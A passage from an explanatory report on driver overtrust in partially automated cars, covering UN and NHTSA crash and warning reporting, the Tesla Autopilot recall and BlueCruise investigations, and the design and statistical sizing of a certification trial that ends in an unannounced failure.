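| All reminders | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Reminders that escalated | 50 | 18 | −64% |
| Reminders that ended without escalating | 950 | 1,242 | +31% |
| Share of reminders that escalated | 5.0% | 1.4% | −71% |

If the carmaker reports only escalations, the authority sees a 64% improvement but not that drivers triggered the monitor 26% more often. These figures are invented, but the changes match those that Mueller and colleagues found between Tesla drivers' first and fourth weeks, as the drivers learned to end the reminders sooner. UNECE's table includes neither row, only the few cases in which a driver ignored every warning.

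A rise in reminders doesn't prove that overtrust is growing. An update may have made the monitor more sensitive, or owners may have used the system on different roads. Glance data would help identify the cause. If drivers look away for longer than before, their behaviour has changed, but if only the number of reminders has risen, the monitor is the more likely explanation.

A change in the mix of drivers can also hide a rise in one group's reminder rate. Suppose new owners trigger 0.8 reminders per 1,000 kilometres and experienced owners trigger 1.2. If each group drives half of a million kilometres, they trigger 1,000 reminders in total. The next year, strong sales raise the new owners' share of the distance to 80%, while the rate among experienced owners climbs to 1.4. If the total distance and the new owners' rate stay the same, the total falls to 920.

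Year 2: (800 × 0.8) + (200 × 1.4) = 920 reminders

The total has fallen by 8%, although new owners are no more attentive than before and experienced owners trigger a sixth more reminders per kilometre. An authority would notice this only if the carmaker separated the figures for new and experienced owners.

### The recorder in a Level 3 car

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, requires a recorder that stores each activation and deactivation of the system, each takeover request, the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops and serious failures. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. One possible reason for a takeover request is that the driver is unavailable.

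The recorder's main purpose is to establish whether the driver or the system was driving at a given moment. Investigators can also use it to estimate how long a takeover took, by comparing the time of the request with the time of the deactivation that followed. The estimate is rough, because times are recorded to the nearest second and an average takeover takes less than three seconds, but it would still show if a driver took ten. The recorder doesn't log individual glances, and its entries stay in the car unless someone with a legal right to them retrieves them.

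Putting this recorder in a Level 2 car would solve only part of the problem, because in a silent failure there is no takeover request to log and the driver is legally in control throughout. A Level 2 recorder would need to store attention warnings, and ideally the gaze data behind them. GlobalAutoRegs' list of UN documents includes a British proposal from September 2024 to add Level 2 data to the automated-driving recorder. In late 2025, the drafting group received two documents on data storage for Level 2 systems, one from ETSC.

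Cars also have event data recorders, which save data around a crash. The UN rule on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, sets minimum requirements for what they collect and how well the data survive the impact. A 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would add the Level 2 monitor's warnings and distraction warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision, and drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before it.

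The proposed 240-second record would cover nearly 9 kilometres of driving at 130 km/h. It would have included the alerts that the San Antonio driver received 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Investigators would no longer have to depend on whatever data each carmaker had chosen to keep. But the recorder saves this history only if there is a crash, so it can't show whether the same driver was more careful in his first week with the car, or how many others drive the same way without crashing.

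For cars at Level 3 and above, regulators are relying more on evidence from the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN adopted a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026, after its drafters told the UN forum in March that it puts more weight on carmakers' safety management, safety cases, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

### Crash reports in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. Under the order's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, a Level 2 crash is reportable if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash had one of these results:

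- someone died or went to hospital;
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed.

Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the only consequence was that the car needed towing. They have five days to report a reportable crash after they learn of it.

The American window is six times as long as the UN's, so it includes more of the crashes that happen while a driver is still regaining control. But an authority that receives UN reports can calculate crashes per million kilometres. NHTSA can't do this from the crash reports alone, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive with the system on. Companies whose cars transmit more data may also appear to have more crashes.

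Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months after they happened. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot shows how much more an agency can learn when it demands detailed records. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or Autopilot not being in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reported that the investigation covered at least 13 fatal crashes.

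To judge whether a driver had enough time, investigators need to know when the hazard came into view and when the driver acted. They can't get those times from a count of crashes or a yearly total of deactivations.

Tesla filed a recall of every model with Autopilot on 12 December 2023. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* quotes the filing's statement that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, among other changes, made the attention checks stricter. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, its *EA22002 Close Resume* concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings had in some circumstances been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

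When NHTSA closed that case, it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. One concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it, as ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA listed 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. In five, the driver had apparently switched off steering assistance by accident while cruise control stayed on.

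NHTSA's engineers also tested the update, and with the camera covered they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That is troubling for drivers who block the camera, but it doesn't show how the update affects drivers whose camera works. The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA described both analyses as preliminary and said it would go on to evaluate the warnings.

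By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This official measure of progress suits a recall that replaces a faulty part, because a car with the new part is repaired. When the defect is that drivers misuse the system, installing the software fixes it only if drivers then misuse the system less. A better measure would compare how often the same drivers triggered warnings, and how long they looked away, before and after the update.

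### The BlueCruise investigations

Two federal agencies investigated the fatal BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NHTSA opened its case in April 2024 and moved it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. This more detailed stage, which can lead to a recall, covered about 129,000 Mustang Mach-E cars. The NTSB, which can't order a recall, completed its investigation in 2026.

The NTSB could describe the San Antonio driver's final glances to a tenth of a second because Ford's system had stored its gaze estimates and alerts. A yearly UN report would have included the crash only in its count of serious crashes. Nothing else in the report would have indicated that the driver had been looking at a screen, because he never ignored the warnings long enough to trigger an automatic stop.

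Detailed gaze records would also include the monitor's mistakes, so an authority would need to check samples of the records against video. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the monitor probably misread the driver's gaze.

### The case for fuller records

In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked for standard records of what the driver and the automation do before a crash, and for reports of how far cars travel with the automation on. The UN rule now covers the distance but still omits most of the driver's behaviour.

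Another reason to include more than crashes is that regular reports are meant to help regulators see trends. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, written for automated vehicles in Britain, proposes periodic reports for this purpose. Crashes are too rare to reveal a trend in attention quickly, but ordinary warnings are common enough to reveal one within months. In July 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed changing the UN's reporting requirements for Level 2. The drafting group has since paused its work while it waits for concrete proposals, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group wants feedback on how the existing rules work in practice. Fuller reports could provide some of that feedback.

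A useful report could be short. It could give the number of warnings at each stage, the distribution of how long drivers looked away from the road, and how long they took to take over when asked. Each measure would be broken down by software version and by how far each car had driven with the system on.

Privacy is a serious objection to collecting this information. A minute-by-minute record of someone's gaze and location could reveal a great deal about them, and an insurer or prosecutor might want to use it. Reporting only totals for thousands of cars would avoid most of the risk, and distance driven with the system on could stand in for the driver's experience without identifying anyone. But this measure would combine the experience of people who share a car, and a total can't show whether attention has declined generally or a few drivers are very inattentive. Reporting the share of cars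 with, say, more than 20 warnings per 1,000 kilometres would help with the second problem.

Data volume is a better argument against video than against fuller reporting. An hour of video at two megabits per second takes up 900 megabytes. If a driver looks away 30 times a minute and the car stores eight bytes per glance, an hour of glances takes up about 14 kilobytes, roughly 60,000 times less. The car could also count the glances by length and send only the counts.

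Carmakers may also object that detailed figures would reveal how their monitors work or give competitors an unfair advantage. NHTSA already lets companies claim confidentiality for some parts of a crash report, including the software version and the description of what happened. That protects the company but withholds much of what an outside researcher would need. Under the UN rule, the figures go to the approval authority, which could examine the details in confidence and publish only rates.

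Published warning rates would make a strict monitor look bad. A carmaker whose cars warn after three seconds will report more warnings than one whose cars wait for five, even if their drivers behave identically. The first carmaker could then improve its figures by making its monitor more lenient. How long drivers look away from the road is a fairer basis for comparison, because delaying the warning doesn't reduce the recorded time.

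## Which tests would notice trust that forms quickly?

A test can detect trust that forms quickly only if the driver's trust can affect the result. Suppose a laboratory runs the same tests on a buyer's first day with a car and again a week later, when she has come to trust it. If a test measures how soon the car warns a test driver who has been told to stare at the footwell, the result will be the same both times. The buyer's own glances, or when she brakes for a stopped car, might well change.

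### Five conditions

To register trust that forms within minutes or days, a test has to meet five conditions:

- The drivers are ordinary people who are new to the system.
- The assistance is on.
- Drivers use it for long enough for trust to grow.
- They meet a hazard that the car does not announce.
- Testers measure the driver's response as well as the car's warning.

A professional test driver knows the system's limits and looks where the procedure requires, so her behaviour doesn't show how a buyer would behave. Newcomers matter because trust can change fastest at the start, and testers can see how quickly it changes only if they observe drivers from the beginning. In the Japanese simulator experiment, most of the rise in trust came before the end of a short practice drive. Testing should also continue after the novelty has gone, since experienced owners arguably do most of the driving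 and their habits may therefore matter more for safety. The Department for Transport cites a 2021 study of everyday driving in which experienced users were nearly twice as likely to do other tasks with Level 2 assistance on as when driving manually, while less experienced users tended to do fewer with it on.

The assistance has to be on during the test because drivers can't learn to trust lane centring that is switched off. A test without assistance might be simpler, and the camera would see the same eyes, but other parts of the monitoring change when the assistance is on. Euro NCAP then allows a longer delay before the warning, and a drowsiness monitor that relies on steering loses much of its evidence because the car is steering itself.

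Short exposure can make a system look safer than it is. A review by the UK Department for Transport found four road studies in which drivers were as engaged with Level 2 assistance as in manual driving, but all four tested people who had no experience of the automation. Novelty may have kept them alert, and a brief test would miss any later decline. Nobody knows how much exposure is enough, so any minimum would be partly arbitrary. In one experiment, trust in adaptive cruise control levelled off after about three and a half hours, but a road study in the UK review found no change in trust after an hour with Level 2. Half an hour would probably capture the fastest changes, while changes that build up between trips require several sessions on different days.

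The hazard must come without an alarm, because an alarm can prompt a trusting driver to act as quickly as a watchful one. Silent failures are dangerous partly because they are rare, since a driver who has never seen the car fail has little reason to expect it. Their rarity is therefore a weak reason to call a staged failure unrealistic. A more serious problem is that testers can surprise each driver only once, which makes the test expensive but not invalid.

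Checking that a warning comes on time tests the car but doesn't show what the driver does next. Lee and colleagues found that drivers reacted later and had smaller safety margins with the assistance on, which a test of gaze alone would have missed. UNECE already makes carmakers allow for the driver's reaction time. Testing a large and varied group would reduce the influence of any one driver's age, sleep or temperament, which carmakers can fairly say they don't control.

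### How the existing tests compare

The table applies these conditions to what each procedure requires, or to what researchers usually do.

| Test | Ordinary new drivers | Assistance on | Enough exposure | Unannounced hazard | Driver's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN approval tests | Not required | Yes | No | Testers know about it | No |
| EU drowsiness test | Ordinary, not always new | Not required | No | No | Sleepiness only |
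| EU distraction test | Not required | Not required | No | No | No |
| Euro NCAP spot tests | No | Only in the assistance grading | No | No | No |
| IIHS spot tests | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Takeover trials | Often | Yes, mostly Level 3 | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |
| Vigilance tasks | Often | Usually | Within one drive | Drivers expect it | Yes |
| Repeated-drive studies | Usually | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Usually |
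| In-service records | Yes, mixed with others | Yes | Yes | By chance | Very little |

None of the approval or rating tests would detect fast-forming trust. The UN tests include hazards that the car may fail to handle, but the person at the wheel knows what is coming. The EU drowsiness test comes closer because its volunteers' state really changes during the drive, but the change is in sleepiness rather than trust.

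Each research method lacks something different. Most takeover trials announce the hazard. In a vigilance task, people watch for a signal they know will come. Repeated-drive studies come closest to meeting all five conditions, and the Munich experiment by Nkusi and colleagues met them. Victor and colleagues had already shown that a single session can reveal overtrust if an unannounced obstacle follows half an hour of reliable automation.

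In-service records cover far more drivers than any experiment, including every new owner. But carmakers have to report so little of this data that drivers' trust could grow across a whole fleet without changing any figure in the yearly UN report.

A test that doesn't measure trust can still help to limit its consequences. Suppose a driver trusts her car enough to read a message for ten seconds at 130 km/h. She travels 361 metres without looking at the road. If the monitor warns her after three seconds and she looks up a second later, the distance falls by 60%, to 144 metres. The spot test that checked this warning didn't measure her trust. A vigilance experiment may show that attention declines, but it protects nobody until someone uses the result to change a car or a rule.

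### The case for spot tests

Spot tests are repeatable and cheap. With practice, test drivers get almost the same warning time on every run. If a car fails, the carmaker can see which direction of gaze the camera missed and correct the problem. One person can carry out the whole EU distraction test without putting anyone in danger. Volunteers are much less consistent, so the same car might pass with one group and fail with another.

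A monitor can interrupt a long glance away from the road without measuring trust. The same warning works whether the driver trusts the car too much, is bored or is looking for her sunglasses. Researchers still struggle to tell these drivers apart, so regulators have good reason to test how the monitor responds to long glances, whatever their cause.

This defence only works against long glances away from the road. It doesn't help when a driver watches a stopped car ahead and waits for the automation to brake. It is also weak for drivers who have learned to look up just before each warning.

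ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), also known as ISO/TS 5283-1:2025, provides useful terms for this gap. The international standards body published it in October 2025 as background on driver monitoring at Level 2. It defines driver readiness as the driver's current ability to safely take over some or all of the driving, and divides it into three parts:

- **availability**, which includes being alert, able to receive a signal and physically able to act;
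- **engagement** in the parts of the driving task that remain with the driver;
- **intention to intervene**, which covers how the driver decides to act.

Spot tests check for signs that the driver is unavailable, such as closed eyes, or poorly engaged, such as looking at a phone. None of the approval or rating tests in the table checks whether the driver intends to intervene, and overtrust can weaken that intention even when the driver is alert and watching. ISO reports that the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment were asked why they had not responded, and said they had trusted the car to avoid the collision. People may invent reasons after the event, but this answer fits what the drivers did. Victor and colleagues concluded that an important part of engagement is understanding the need to act, which neither gaze nor hands on the wheel can establish.

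ISO also lists four matters to consider when validating a monitor: what drivers do without one, how far the monitor reduces unwanted behaviour, how the car and monitor together affect safety in realistic difficult cases, and what happens to safety on the road. These cover much more than whether a warning arrives on time. However, the document contains no technical requirements, so a carmaker can't fail it. In practice, it is mainly useful because an authority could use it to ask a carmaker which parts of readiness a monitor measures and what evidence the carmaker has for the rest.

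### A trial that ends in a silent failure

A better certification test could add a trial with new drivers to the existing spot tests. The authority would recruit people who resemble likely buyers and have never used the system. They would get only the instructions a buyer gets, then drive for about 40 minutes on each of five days with the assistance and the production monitor on.

In the last session, the car would approach a stopped vehicle without slowing or giving a warning. Testers would have to create this failure deliberately, for example by making the software ignore the stopped vehicle. UNECE already allows testers to induce errors artificially when checking how a car responds to faults. The hazard should be one that an attentive driver can avoid. A separate group of drivers could confirm this by facing the same hazard while driving manually.

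The main result would be whether each driver brakes or steers in time. Testers should also record gaze, trust ratings and foot position. In a road study that the Department for Transport reviewed, drivers using adaptive cruise control kept their feet on or above the accelerator about two-thirds of the time, but did so less as the drive went on. Foot position is easy to film and may show that a driver has relaxed while still watching the road, although some drivers may move their feet only to stretch their legs.

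A second group should experience the same failure on the first day, a comparison the Munich experiment lacked. If drivers respond worse on the fifth day than this group does on the first, exposure to the system is the likely reason. Boredom could explain part of the difference, so the trust ratings would also be needed to interpret it. Some drivers should experience the failure on the third or fourth day, because people may expect a surprise in the final session.

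### How many drivers would it take?

Suppose that *n* drivers meet the failure and all of them respond in time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 59 drivers, the bound is 4.95%, so even if all of them respond, nearly one driver in 20 could still fail to respond in wider use. To bring the bound down to 1%, the authority would need 299 drivers, all responding, and for 0.1% it would need 2,995. These rates apply to drivers who encounter this particular failure, not to ordinary trips, and they hold only if the volunteers are a random sample of the people who will use the car.

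A rule that allowed no failures would also reject many good designs. The three rules in the table all keep the upper bound at or just below 5%.

| Drivers | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

A trial with 59 drivers has a 45% chance of rejecting a car that only one driver in 100 would fail to control. The larger trial is fairer to the carmaker without making it easier for a bad design to pass.

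Small trials are still useful for finding large problems. In Victor and colleagues' experiment, 28% of drivers crashed. If a new car had the same crash rate, there would be only about a 4% chance that none of ten volunteers would crash. Ten people, the minimum for the EU drowsiness test, would probably be enough to expose a problem of that size, but if none of them crashed, the upper bound on the crash rate would still be 26%.

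Comparing the first day with the fifth takes more people. Testers would need about 100 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 25% at the usual 5% significance threshold. A rise from 10% to 15% would be much harder to detect.

### Cost, ethics and simulators

A trial that gives 124 drivers five sessions each has 620 sessions. At six sessions a day, it would occupy one simulator for about 103 working days, or roughly five months. Running a separate trial for every model would be a heavy burden, but UNECE defines a vehicle type by the design of its assistance system and the features that affect its performance, so one trial could cover all the cars of one type. Software updates are a harder problem. It would be reasonable to repeat the trial only when an update changes the monitor or the hazards the system can handle, though carmakers and authorities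 would probably disagree about which updates qualify.

The main ethical difficulty is that researchers can't describe the failure in advance without spoiling the test. They can ask volunteers to consent to unexpected events, let them stop at any time, and explain the deception afterwards. They couldn't justify staging the failure on a public road, but on a test track a soft target and a second set of brakes would remove most of the physical danger. Driving into even a foam car can still be frightening. After several sessions in which everything worked, volunteers may also use a similar system in their own cars. When researchers explain the deception, they should therefore tell every volunteer, including those who responded well, what real systems can't do.

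A simulator avoids the physical danger, but its failure rate may differ from that on a road. A 5% pass mark is meaningful only if the two rates are close. The comparison between the first and fifth days depends less on this, so at first regulators would do better to use simulators for that comparison than for a strict pass mark.

An annex to UNECE Regulation No. 171 already provides a framework for judging simulators. It describes "driver-in-the-loop" testing, in which a person operates a simulated car so that testers can study how people and automation interact. It recommends that carmakers justify how closely their simulations match the real world for the purpose of each test. For this trial, an authority could ask for a smaller group to face the same failure on a test track. Testing twenty drivers would reveal a large mismatch between the simulator and track results, but not a difference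 of a few percentage points.

Carmakers could also question whether the problem is large enough to justify the expense. ISO cites studies of crash records and insurance data that found no effect of Level 2 use on road safety, good or bad. Those findings are a reasonable argument for trying the test as research, or as an optional part of a consumer rating, before making it compulsory. But overtrust could still be causing crashes if the assistance prevents about as many others.

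### Can older research replace a new trial?

Regulators could save money by relying on published experiments. The Department for Transport commissioned its review, published in March 2026, partly to see how far existing research could inform rules for newer systems. The National Centre for Social Research, which carried out the review, started with 6,210 papers, found 102 that met its criteria, and chose the 59 most relevant and highest-quality studies.

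Thirty of the 59 studies involved real driving, but only five followed people's everyday use over a long period. Many of the others consisted of a single drive or a short exposure, often with a researcher present and instructions on when to use the system. Samples were often small, and the reviewers found no study that reported calculating how many participants it needed. A study that found no change in trust or attention may therefore have been too small to detect one. Twenty-seven of the studies came from the United States and only one took place in the United Kingdom, where roads, rules and driving habits are different.

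The review warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on this research when they consider DCAS, especially systems that start manoeuvres by themselves. It calls for separate studies of how drivers manage their attention and interact with these systems. The caution is well founded because the review includes data from as early as 2017, while Regulation No. 171 took effect only in September 2024.

Newer cars have stricter monitors and automation that makes fewer mistakes, so they could turn out better or worse than the older studies suggest. Drivers probably still tend to trust a system more as they use it, but the percentages who looked away or failed to respond in the older studies are much less likely to apply to newer cars.

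According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a 2026 draft supplement to Regulation No. 171 would add a paragraph to the introduction saying that the regulation is based on current technology and subject to continuous review based on data. The summary doesn't mention trials with new drivers, so the data could still come mostly from crashes and tests of the car.
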